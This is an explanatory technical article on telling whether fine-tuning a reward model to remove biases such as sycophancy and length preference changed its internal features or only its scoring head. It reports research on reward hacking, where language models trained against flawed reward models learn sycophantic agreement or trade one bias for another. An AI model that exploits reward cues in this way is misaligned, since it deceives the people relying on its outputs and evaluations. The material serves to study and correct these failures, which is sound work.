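# How to tell whether fine-tuning changed a reward model's features or only its final readout

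## Reward models, their repair, and the places where a fix can act

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use it to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Errors in the scores carry over into the language model's behaviour.

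Reward models commonly make the error of rewarding length, formatting or agreement instead of whatever made a response good. This can happen because the responses people prefer also tend to be longer, better formatted or more agreeable than the ones they reject. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trace the error to the training objective, which does not require the model to separate the causes of quality from properties that usually accompany them in the data. From here on, a *cue* is a property of a prompt or response that changes the reward without being valid evidence of quality. The *cue gap* is the reward of a response with the cue minus the reward of the same response without it.

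Further training (fine-tuning) can shrink the cue gap. For example, the original model might give 3 extra points to a response that opens with "I agree with you", and the repaired model might give none. The scores alone don't show whether the network has stopped representing agreement, or still represents it as clearly as before but in a way that no longer affects the score. Telling these apart requires knowing how the network gets from text to a score.

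### From text to a score

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer reads them and adds to them. The running vector at a position is called the *residual stream*. Attention heads and MLP blocks both add to it. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each available position a weight and copying in a weighted mix of their information. An MLP block is a small network inside a layer that works on one position at a time. In the decoder-only transformers that reward models usually build on, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole response.

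The score comes from that last vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and put a linear projection in its place. The reward is then

r = w·h + b

Here h is the *final representation*, the residual-stream vector at the last token after a final normalisation step. The weight vector w and the constant b make up the *reward head*. The last token is the last real token, as *CRISP* (2026) specifies, not the padding used to equalise lengths in a batch. Training and scoring both discard the outputs at every other position, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

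Because the head is linear, the cue gap equals w·Δh, where Δh is the difference between the final representations of the two versions of a response, and b cancels out. A gap of zero therefore means either that the cue no longer changes h or that it changes h in a direction to which w gives no weight. *OR Else* (2026) uses a small network with one hidden layer as its head, so this formula does not hold exactly there.

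Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (r⁺) and one rejected (r⁻). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparison, sets the probability that the first beats the second at σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, and it approaches zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as *OR Else* notes. A raw reward of 2 may therefore not mean the same thing in the original model as in the repaired one.

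The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which shrinks toward zero once the model ranks a pair correctly with confidence. Repair training therefore acts on the cue only until the model ranks the pairs correctly. Because the loss doesn't directly constrain the network's internals, any change of weights that produces the correct ranking will do.

Some developers instead use a judge model, an ordinary language model that reads the prompt with both responses and predicts a verdict token, "A" or "B". In the comparison of the two designs in *GRAM* (2025), the judge trains on the probability of the correct verdict token and has no reward head. Its readout is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and the closest equivalent of a reward difference is the gap between the scores of "A" and "B". Most tools for interpreting transformers assume that matrix, so *reward-lens*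 (2026), a software library for scalar reward models, re-derives them for a single vector w. The accompanying paper describes mechanistic work on reward models as rare, which is partly why much of the relevant evidence comes from language models that answer questions.

### One repair, step by step

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that begins with a search for biases. A separate language model, the explainer, reads 50 pairs of responses that the reward model has scored and proposes, in plain words, what behaviour raised the higher-scoring response's score. Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal counts as a potential bias if both edits change the reward as predicted and the reward model had ranked that pair against the human preference. He, Wu and colleagues found six biases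 this way in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, including "verbosity padding" (repeating the same content at greater length) and "contextual mirroring" (restating the user's own details).

To build the new training data, He and colleagues sampled 500 preference pairs for each bias, left the preferred response alone, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to show the bias with its substance otherwise unchanged. They kept a pair only if a second GPT-4o call confirmed that the preferred response was still better and that only the rejected response showed the bias. This left 775 pairs for RM-Mistral-7B. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained the model for three epochs on the Bradley–Terry loss.

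They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a substitute for full fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, so that an input x gives W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with a rank r far smaller than either d or k. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. LoRA can be applied to any subset of the weight matrices. He and colleagues applied it at rank 16 to the query and value projections, which help determine which positions an attention head attends to and what it copies from them.

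Such a fix can change more than the flow of information between positions, because attention in the early layers helps build features and a frozen MLP block gives a different output when its input changes. The reward head may also have changed. He and colleagues list the adapter's targets but do not state whether the head was trained alongside them. According to Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page for PEFT, a widely used LoRA library, the library automatically makes the classification head trainable when the user declares a classification task. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports training an adapter together with the full scoring layer. A statement that LoRA was used is therefore no evidence that the head was unchanged, and the only safe way to find out is to compare the head's weights before and after fine-tuning.

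*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that pairs good responses with versions containing one planted flaw. RM-Mistral-7B scored the good response higher in 70.2% of pairs before the repair and 78.7% after. A control model trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data, with no planted biases, reached 76.2%, so extra training alone accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 points gained. In the sycophancy category, however, the score started at 77.6% and fell to 72.4% with ordinary data but rose to 78.6% with targeted data. Many of the differences between an original and a repaired model may be unrelated to the cue.

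In every targeted pair, the cue sits in the worse response. The model can reduce its loss by ignoring the cue or by penalising it, but to penalise the cue it has to keep detecting it. Srivastava and colleagues use another kind of data, pairing two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. The training target is then a probability of one half, which pulls the score difference toward zero, not below it, though a zero difference can still arise in more than one way.

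### Four places where the gap can close

Suppose a user says that mornings are the best time to write and asks for tips on a routine. Two responses give identical tips, but one opens with "I agree with you." In a simplified picture of the original model, the early layers combine those words with the user's remark to form a feature meaning "this response sides with the user" at the tokens of the phrase. Attention heads in later layers copy the feature to the last token, at the end of the tips. The last layers pass it into h, where it lies partly along w and so raises the score by 3 points.

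An *encoding change* acts at the start of that path. The network represents the cue more weakly where it first computes it, so the vectors at the phrase differ less than before from the vectors at a neutral opening. The more abstract feature that the network builds from the words can fade, though some trace of the words always remains because they are still in the input.

In a *routing change*, the feature is as strong as before at the phrase, but less of it reaches the last token. The attention heads may put less weight on the phrase or copy less from it. Two studies make this plausible, though they examined language models rather than reward models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3, simple classifiers could already detect sycophancy in the early layers, but only a small subset of attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, carried the signal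 clearly. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports that tokens conveying authority draw a growing share of attention as a prompt becomes more insistent, even when its facts stay fixed. If few heads carry a cue, a small adjustment to them could keep it from reaching the last token. But those heads may not drive the output, since a classifier can find information that the network never uses.

In *late cancellation*, the cue does reach the last token, and the last layers cancel its effect on the reward there. They might add an opposing vector worth −3 points along w whenever the phrase is present, or they might rotate the cue's contribution so that Δh keeps its length but w·Δh is zero.

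A *head change* alters w but leaves h unchanged, so that the head gives the cue less weight. Liu and colleagues do this by subtracting from w its component along directions they associate with reward hacking. Training a new head on a frozen network also changes only w.

| Place of the fix | Cue at the phrase | Cue at the last token, before the last layers | Weight of the cue in the head | What changed |
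|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding change | weaker | weaker | as before | features |
| Routing change | as before | weaker | as before | in between |
| Late cancellation | as before | as before | as before | readout |
| Head change | as before | as before | lower | readout |

Late cancellation and head change both count as readout changes, because the cue is still present at the last token and only its conversion into a score differs. Rotating the cue away from w in the last layers has the same effect on the score as rotating w away from the cue in the head. An encoding change is a feature change. Routing falls between them because it leaves the agreement feature intact at the phrase but removes it from the last token. The same fix therefore looks like a readout change to someone who examines the phrase and a feature change to someone who examines only the last token. Both measurements are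 correct, so a claim about features has to name the position and layer it refers to.

A repair can also act in more than one place. If a gap falls by 3 points, weaker encoding could account for 1 point and changes to the head for the other 2.

The example is also easier than most, since the phrase occupies a few known tokens. Among the biases that He and colleagues illustrate, "assertive decisiveness" changes only one word in their sample sentence ("should expect" for "can expect"), but verbosity padding adds a whole sentence that repeats the answer. Length in general isn't located at any single token, because every additional sentence contributes to it, and the network may be able to estimate it at the last token from that token's position alone. The network can then first compute such a cue in the same place where the head reads it, which makes encoding and routing hard to tell apart even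 in principle.

### What depends on the answer

Where a fix acts should affect how easily the bias can return, though this needs testing on any given model. If h still encodes agreement and only the weight on it has changed, a small later update could plausibly restore the old weight. If the fix changed the encoding, the network would first have to rebuild the feature, which should take more training.

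It is less obvious which kind of fix should cover new forms of the cue, and the deeper change may not generalise better. An encoding change learned from "I agree with you" could be specific to that wording and leave "you're quite right" unaffected, whereas a head that no longer uses a general agreement direction would cover both phrases. But a late change can also be the narrower one, if the last layers learn to cancel only the phrase that appeared in training.

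A fix can also remove information the reward model needs. A model that can no longer represent agreement may be worse at detecting when a response endorses a false claim. Length is useful information too, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues in which two remedies for length bias, balancing the data and giving length a separate head, weakened the link between reward and length. They also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. These behavioural results don't show whether the network stopped representing length or still represents it but no longer uses it to compute the reward. A new head might recover the loss if the network still represents length, but not if that representation is gone.

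## Preparing the comparison: paired inputs, reference models and proof that the fix works

Looking inside the two models is worthwhile only if the repair works, so an evaluator first checks from the scores whether the cue gap has closed and stays closed on inputs unlike the repair data. The evaluator also trains a few reference models whose place of change is known in advance, to see what result each diagnostic gives for them.

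### Building the pairs

The comparison uses cue pairs, each of which is one response in two versions, with and without the cue. In the writing-routine example, deleting "I agree with you" leaves the tips unchanged but shortens the response and shifts the position of every later token. Replacing the phrase with a neutral opening of the same number of tokens avoids both problems.

Cues also tend to occur together, so an edit can change two at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 open-ended responses by eight language models to posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. If the responses in a pair differ in both agreement and length, you can't tell which difference the reward model is rewarding.

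Quality pairs keep the cue constant and change the quality of the response, for example by replacing a correct step with a wrong one. The mean reward difference on these pairs, the quality gap, shows whether the repaired model still scores better responses higher. A third set contains edits that affect neither the cue nor the quality, such as a different name for the user's dog. It shows how much any small edit changes the reward and, later in the analysis, the activations.

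*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) builds cue pairs with fixed rules instead of asking a language model to rewrite the text. The rules strip headings and bullet points, cut repeated sentences, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They shorten a response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected response it is paired with. Gentler rules for mathematics and code leave equations and program logic alone. An edited version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original (85% for mathematics, 75% for code), and mathematics and code edits must keep every number.

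These checks are easy to run but weak. For example, deleting "not" from a long answer can reverse its meaning while barely changing the overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may alter useful information or leave part of the cue behind, and they edit only the preferred responses. A person should read at least a sample of the pairs in a diagnostic study, where a few hundred clean pairs are more useful than many thousands of doubtful ones.

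Length is the hardest cue to isolate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is difficult to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterpart of length 50. Cutting half the text usually also removes content. Repeating content already in the answer is safer, but it tests only padding, not length in general.

### Measuring the gap

Wang and colleagues also give the standard that the repaired model should meet. A reward model is *counterfactually invariant* to a cue Z if

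r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been had the cue taken the value z. They credit the definition to earlier work by Veitch and colleagues. In the terms used here, every cue pair must have a gap of zero.

A weaker condition is that rewards have the same distribution with and without the cue. Wang and colleagues train for this condition because it doesn't require cue pairs, and they state that invariance implies it but that it doesn't imply invariance. Suppose two responses score 1 and 3 without the cue, and 3 and 1 with it. The distribution of scores is the same, but the cue has moved each score by 2 points. The average gap is also zero, so an evaluator should look at the individual gaps as well as their mean.

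To compute a confidence interval for the mean gap, the evaluator resamples prompts rather than pairs. Pairs built from the same prompt share most of their text, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. For each resample, the evaluator draws as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes all the pairs for each prompt drawn. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the mean gaps form the interval. The evaluator should use the same resamples for both models so that they can also compute an interval for the change in the gap.

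To show that the gap has closed, it is better to set a tolerance beforehand, say a tenth of the quality gap, and require the whole interval to fall inside it. An interval that merely includes zero isn't proof, because a small test set can produce such an interval even when the gap is large.

A fix can reduce the raw cue gap simply by shrinking all the rewards. Suppose the original model has a cue gap of 3 and a quality gap of 6, and the repaired model has gaps of 1.5 and 3. The cue gap has halved, but its ratio to the quality gap is still 0.5. Reporting this ratio beside the raw gap shows that the cue is worth as much relative to quality as before. *Reward Bias Substitution* also recommends reporting the reward scale before and after a fix, because a change of scale doesn't affect ranking accuracy but does affect a language model trained on the rewards.

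Liu and colleagues add the rejected response to the measurement. They compute the preferred response's margin over it twice, first with the original preferred response y⁺ and then with the edited version y_cf:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

m_cf = r(x, y_cf) − r(x, y⁻)

From these they derive a margin change Δ and a flip indicator F:

Δ = |m − m_cf|

F = 1 if m_cf < 0, and 0 otherwise

The rejected response's reward cancels out of Δ, leaving the absolute size of the cue gap. Positive and negative gaps therefore don't offset each other when Δ is averaged, but the average hides their sign. For example, a repair that turns a 2-point bonus into a 2-point penalty leaves Δ unchanged. F shows whether the preferred response scores below the rejected one after the cue is removed. It also equals 1 for pairs that the model already ranked wrongly with the cue present, so a count of rankings that depended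 on the cue should include only pairs with m > 0.

DynaCF, the training method, uses these quantities to give less weight to pairs on which the model currently depends on the cue. On the hard split of RM-Bench, where the better response is plainer in style than the worse one, it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% with Qwen3-4B as the base model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with Qwen3-8B. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The pairs on which a model depends on the cue evidently change as it learns.

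Evaluators should choose test pairs by a rule that ignores both models' scores. If they pick the pairs on which the original model had the largest score gaps, almost any further training will seem to help, because gaps that are extreme in one model tend to be smaller in another.

### When one bias replaces another

A fix can close a gap and still fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on an open reward model's scores minus a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. Each λ setting (0, 4 and 8) had four training runs. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers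 from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy were the same as before training, so the penalty caused the change. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed the damage. The penalty was applied outside the reward model, so the experiment shows the effects of optimising a corrected score but gives no evidence about the inside of a repaired network.

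The paper sorts outcomes by whether the trained language model's responses improve in true quality and whether their non-target cues change.

| True quality | Other cues unchanged | Other cues shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | no effect | substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

It then proves that scores on a fixed test set can't always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward model, the fix and the test set the same, and produces each of the four outcomes by changing only the language model that training starts from. It uses a simplified mathematical setup, so it shows that a fixed test can mislead, but not how often this happens.

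The same paper re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One adjusts scores after the reward model produces them. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, though, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer responses. Pooling prompts is less likely to mislead with cue pairs, because both versions answer the same prompt, but averaging over different kinds of prompts can still hide opposite effects.

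None of the 30 published mitigation works that the paper surveys reports enough to rule out substitution. The paper proposes letting a language model optimise against the repaired reward model and examining the outputs. The version that needs the least compute is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to each prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The evaluator compares the responses selected by the original and repaired reward models for correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, then repeats the comparison with a language model from a different family.

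Substitution also makes it harder to locate the fix inside the model. If the length gap shrank while the confidence gap grew, the internal differences between the two models come from both changes. The evaluator should therefore measure the gap for several cues in both models before examining their internals, then run the diagnostics on every cue whose gap changed.

### New wordings, new positions and justified cues

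A fix may have taught the model about only one phrase. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the opening "Yes, you are right." to a share of their training pairs, usually in the preferred response, and then to rejected responses at test time. When 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on normal test pairs to 79.7% on altered ones, while the accuracy of a model trained with their debiasing method fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. When 20% contained it, the two models lost about the same amount, 2.1 and 2.4 points.

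Because the phrase and its position were the same in training and testing, these results don't show whether the method reduces the effect of agreement in general. The sycophancy experiment by Wang and colleagues has a similar limit, because it tested for a single phrase and would have missed a language model that had learned to agree using different words. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt from language models trained with different reward models, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained "Yes, you are right." This happened for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model and 19.78% with the better of their two corrected versions.

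The test set should therefore include wordings that the repair data lacked and place the cue at the start, middle and end of responses. If the gap closes only for the trained phrase at the start, the fix is narrow, and any internal result applies only to that phrase.

It should also include cases where the cued response really is better. For example, the user may be right, or the longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one leaves out. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the user's suggested answer was correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true. A reward model that penalises agreement will do well when the agreeable response is worse and badly when it is better. Reporting accuracy separately for the two cases reveals this difference, which a single average can hide.

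### Reference models

Most diagnostics will report some difference between any two versions of a network. To judge whether a difference is large, the evaluator needs reference models for which it is already known whether the features changed or only the readout. Three are usually enough, and each should start from the original model.

The first is trained on unrelated data, with the same number of pairs and steps, learning rate and adapter settings as the repair. He and colleagues trained a control of this kind, and it accounted for much of their repaired model's gain on RewardHackBench. Here it shows how much the internal measurements move under fine-tuning alone. Its cue gap should stay close to the original model's. If the gap closes, the data were related to the cue, and the evaluator needs different data. Two or three training runs with different random seeds show how much the readings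 vary by chance.

For the head-only model, the evaluator freezes the network and retrains only the reward head on the repair data. The activations stay identical to the original model's, so any measure of the features alone must show no change, which makes this model a good test for software errors. Measures that use the head's weights will change at every layer where they are applied, even though the layers themselves are the same. One example is the reward lens, which projects intermediate activations onto the head.

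The remaining model needs less information about the cue in its final representation. Li and colleagues provide a way to train one, which they call DIR. It rests on *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells about B and is zero when the two are independent. Their ideal objective is to maximise

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b)

where "preference" is the model's predicted choice, b records which response has more of the cue, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For length, b is 1 if the preferred response is longer and 0 if it is not.

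Neither quantity can be computed directly, so Li and colleagues substitute bounds. The usual Bradley–Terry loss L takes the place of the first term. For the second, they train a small two-layer classifier q to predict b from the difference between the two final representations, d = h⁺ − h⁻. In a batch of B pairs, the estimate of the cue information is

Î = (1/B) Σᵢ [ log q(bᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | dᵢ) ]

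The first part is high when the classifier assigns a high probability to a pair's true label. The second part does the same calculation with the labels of all the pairs in the batch. If d carries no information about the cue, the two are equal on average and Î is near zero. The reward model minimises L + λÎ while the classifier keeps training to predict b, so the reward model has to remove whatever the classifier finds. (The printed loss has the opposite sign in front of the estimate, which taken literally would encourage cue information. The bound from which Li and colleagues derive it requires the sign used here.)

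The method relies on the fact that the preference can't contain more information about the cue than the representations it is computed from:

I(preference; b) ≤ I(final representations; b)

Removing the cue from the representations therefore removes it from the preference. But a head change can also remove it from the preference without changing the representations, so a DIR model and a head-only model are useful opposite cases to compare.

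How well the penalty works depends on λ. With λ = 1, the setting Li and colleagues chose, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Raising λ to 10 increased accuracy on the hard split from 47.88% to 64.41%, but reduced it on the easy split, where the better response is also the more elaborate one, from 88.93% to 74.85%. A successful fix should cause part of that loss, since a model that ignored style would do equally well on both splits. The normal split gives a cleaner estimate of the damage because its paired responses match in style, and accuracy there fell from 73.59% to 71.29%. Accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, also dropped sharply at λ = 10.

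Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different penalty. On film reviews that mentioned music, the version of their method that reduced bias most cut it from 13.49 to 2.86, where zero means no bias, but also lowered accuracy from 73.98% to 55.73%. Their method is less suitable as a reference because the printed objective applies the penalty to the reward, although the text describes a penalty on the latent representation. Changing the readout alone can satisfy a penalty on the reward.

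DIR also has limits as a reference. It penalises cue information only at the last token, so earlier layers may still represent agreement at the phrase. It can therefore test whether a diagnostic detects lost information in the final representation, but not whether the diagnostic can tell an encoding change from a routing change. DIR's small classifier may also miss information that a different one would find, so the evaluator has to confirm with a newly trained probe that the cue has become harder to detect. A reference for encoding changes could apply the same penalty to the cue's tokens in an earlier layer, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

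| Reference model | What is known about it | What a sound diagnostic should report |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated data | cue gap still open | the background level of change |
| Head only | all activations as in the original | no feature change |
| Penalised representation | less cue information at the last token, if a new probe confirms it | a feature change at the last token, above the background level |

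The head-only and penalised models should close the cue gap by about as much as the repair does. Otherwise a diagnostic might separate them only because one still rewards the cue and the other doesn't. If retraining the head closes only part of the gap, the evaluator can compare that model with a penalised one whose training was stopped when it had closed the gap by the same amount. A diagnostic that gives similar readings for all three references can't be used to judge the real repair.

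### Checklist before opening the models

- **Same tokens.** Give every model identical token sequences, with the same chat template and the same truncation limit. Check that the reward comes from the same last token in each, and record where the cue begins and ends.
- **Same precision.** Run all models in the same number format, preferably 32-bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so a small cue gap can be a rounding effect.
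- **Same treatment of adapters.** Merge every adapter into the weights or leave every adapter separate, because merging can itself alter the scores slightly. Compare the reward heads' weights as well.
- **Held-out prompts.** Keep the test prompts out of the repair data and out of the reference models' training data. Set aside a further group of prompts for fitting probes and cue directions.
- **Written predictions.** For each diagnostic, write down what an encoding change, a routing change, a late cancellation and a head change would each produce. Set the thresholds on the reference models, and only then run the diagnostic on the repaired model.

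## Splitting the repair into a feature part and a head part

The training record can partly answer the question without any measurements. If the developers froze the reward head, the change that closed the cue gap was in the network below it. If they trained only the head, the final representation h and its features did not change. The evaluator should confirm either claim by comparing the saved weights.

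Many repairs train both the features and the head. The reward is a dot product of the head's weights and the final representation, so the evaluator can divide the change in the cue gap exactly into a feature part and a head part.

### The exact split

Let w be the original head's weights and d the cue's shift, the difference Δh that the cue makes to the original model's final representation. Let w′ and d′ be the same quantities in the repaired model, so that the cue gap is w·d before the repair and w′·d′ after it. Writing w′ as w + (w′ − w) and d′ as d + (d′ − d), and multiplying out, gives

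w′·d′ − w·d = w·(d′ − d) + (w′ − w)·d + (w′ − w)·(d′ − d)

The feature part, w·(d′ − d), is how much the gap would have changed if only the network had changed. The head part, (w′ − w)·d, is how much it would have changed if only the head had changed. The last term, (w′ − w)·(d′ − d), is an interaction that can be nonzero only if both changed.

Suppose the final representation has just two coordinates, with w = (1, 0.8) and d = (0.1, 2). The first coordinate adds 0.1 to the gap and the second adds 1.6, for a total of 1.7. Three different repairs bring the gap down to 0.3:

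| Repair | Shift d′ | Head w′ | Feature part | Head part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | (0.1, 0.25) | (1, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | (0.1, 2) | (1, 0.1) | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0.2) | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

In the mixed repair, the feature part and the head part add up to −2.0, although the gap fell by only 1.4, because the two parts overlap. Once the network has halved the shift, the new head has less left to reduce. If you apply the network's change first, it accounts for 0.8 of the fall and the head for 0.6. If you apply the head's change first, it accounts for 1.2 and the network for 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 for the network and 0.9 for the head, but this is only a convention. It is better to report the feature part (−0.8), the head part (−1.2) and the overlap (+0.6).

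### Exchanging the heads

To measure the terms, the evaluator puts each head on each network and records the cue gap for all four combinations. For the mixed repair, the results are:

| | Original head | Repaired head |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Repaired network | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The feature part is 0.9 − 1.7 = −0.8 and the head part is 0.5 − 1.7 = −1.2. The total change is 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4, and subtracting both parts from it leaves an interaction of +0.6.

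This takes very little computing. The evaluator runs each network once on the cue pairs and saves the final representations, then checks that w·h + b reproduces the reward each model actually gives before multiplying the representations by both heads. If the rewards don't match, the saved vector probably comes from the wrong token or from before the final normalisation.

The split holds for each pair, and averaging its terms over all pairs gives the same result as computing them from the average shift. The exchange also works for heads with a hidden layer. The four gaps still define the three parts, but the parts are no longer dot products. For a judge model that answers "A" or "B", w is the difference between the output weights of the two tokens.

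The size of w′ − w is a poor guide to the size of the head part. A head change of length 0.01 can move the gap by up to 0.01 times the length of d, which is half a point if d has length 50. A much larger head change at right angles to d would leave the gap unchanged.

The evaluator should run the same calculation on the quality pairs, because halving the head's weights shrinks every gap and still counts as a head part. Running it on the reference models is also worthwhile. The feature part must be exactly zero for the head-only model.

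### What the split depends on

In the head-only repair, the shift is d = (0.1, 2) and the head is w′ = (1, 0.1). If we divide the second coordinate of every final representation by 8 and multiply the second weight in the head by 8, each product of a coordinate and its weight stays the same, so the reward for every input does too. But the shift becomes (0.1, 0.25) and the head becomes (1, 0.8), the same values as in the network-only repair. The split now assigns the whole fall to the features instead of the head, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

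The same is true of any invertible matrix A. Replacing h with Ah and w with A⁻ᵀw leaves all rewards unchanged, but it can move any amount of the repair between the feature part and the head part.

This can happen in most transformers, because the final normalisation ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and the head then multiplies that coordinate by a weight. Lowering a gain has the same effect on the reward as lowering the corresponding weight. If the developers froze the head but trained the gains, the repair could therefore be equivalent to a head change. An evaluator can remove this ambiguity by treating the product of gain and weight as the head and taking h from before the gains are applied. Other equivalent changes, spread over many layers, would still be possible.

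The split therefore has meaning only in the coordinates that the repaired model inherited from the original. Those coordinates are usually a reasonable basis, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and the loss does not favor rescaling them. The split would be meaningless for two reward models trained separately. A partial check is to put the original head on the repaired network and test whether it still ranks ordinary quality pairs about as well as before. A large drop in accuracy means the coordinates have drifted too far, but even if accuracy is stable, coordinates that matter only for the cue may have drifted.

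The evaluator can also test whether any change of head could have produced the repair, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The evaluator fits a new head to the original model's final representations so that it predicts the repaired model's rewards, then tests it on held-out cue and quality pairs. If the fitted head reproduces both gaps, a head change would have been enough, though the repair may have worked some other way. If it fails by much more than a head fitted to the rewards of the unrelated-data model, the repaired network computes something that no linear readout of the old representation provides. The fit needs many more responses than the representation has coordinates, or it will succeed by chance. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues tested with HARVE have 4,096 coordinates.

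The split can also count a readout change as a feature change, because the feature part includes everything below the head. Suppose the early layers of the repaired model represent agreement as strongly as before and attention carries it to the last token, but the last layers add (0, −1.75) whenever the phrase is present. This is a readout change called late cancellation, but the shift becomes (0.1, 0.25) and the split is the same as for the network-only repair. An encoding change or a routing change could produce the same numbers. To tell the three apart, the evaluator has to examine earlier layers, for instance by projecting each one onto the head, or swap whole layers between the models as well as heads.

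### Retraining only the last layer

Repairing only the readout became common in image classification before anyone tried it on reward models. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies classifiers that rely on misleading features. In one of its datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds. All but 240 of the 4,795 training images show land birds against land backgrounds or water birds against water backgrounds, so an ordinary classifier learns to use the background.

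Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network as usual, then replaced its last layer and kept the rest fixed. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird. They compared the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. A group is a combination of the correct label and the misleading feature. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

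| Dataset | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The new layer lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the fault lay mainly in the weights given to the features rather than in the features themselves. Another of their experiments shows a limit to retraining only the last layer. When shape and texture pointed to different answers, a standard image classifier went by shape in 21.4% of cases. A new last layer trained on images stripped of their texture raised this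 to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

In a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether group DRO, when it succeeds, improves the features or only their weighting. This is almost the same question as the one about repaired reward models. They fitted new last layers to both an ordinary network and one trained with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% for the ordinary network and went from 90.6% to 90.0% for the group DRO network. In all six datasets, none of the robust training methods kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points once both networks had new last layers.

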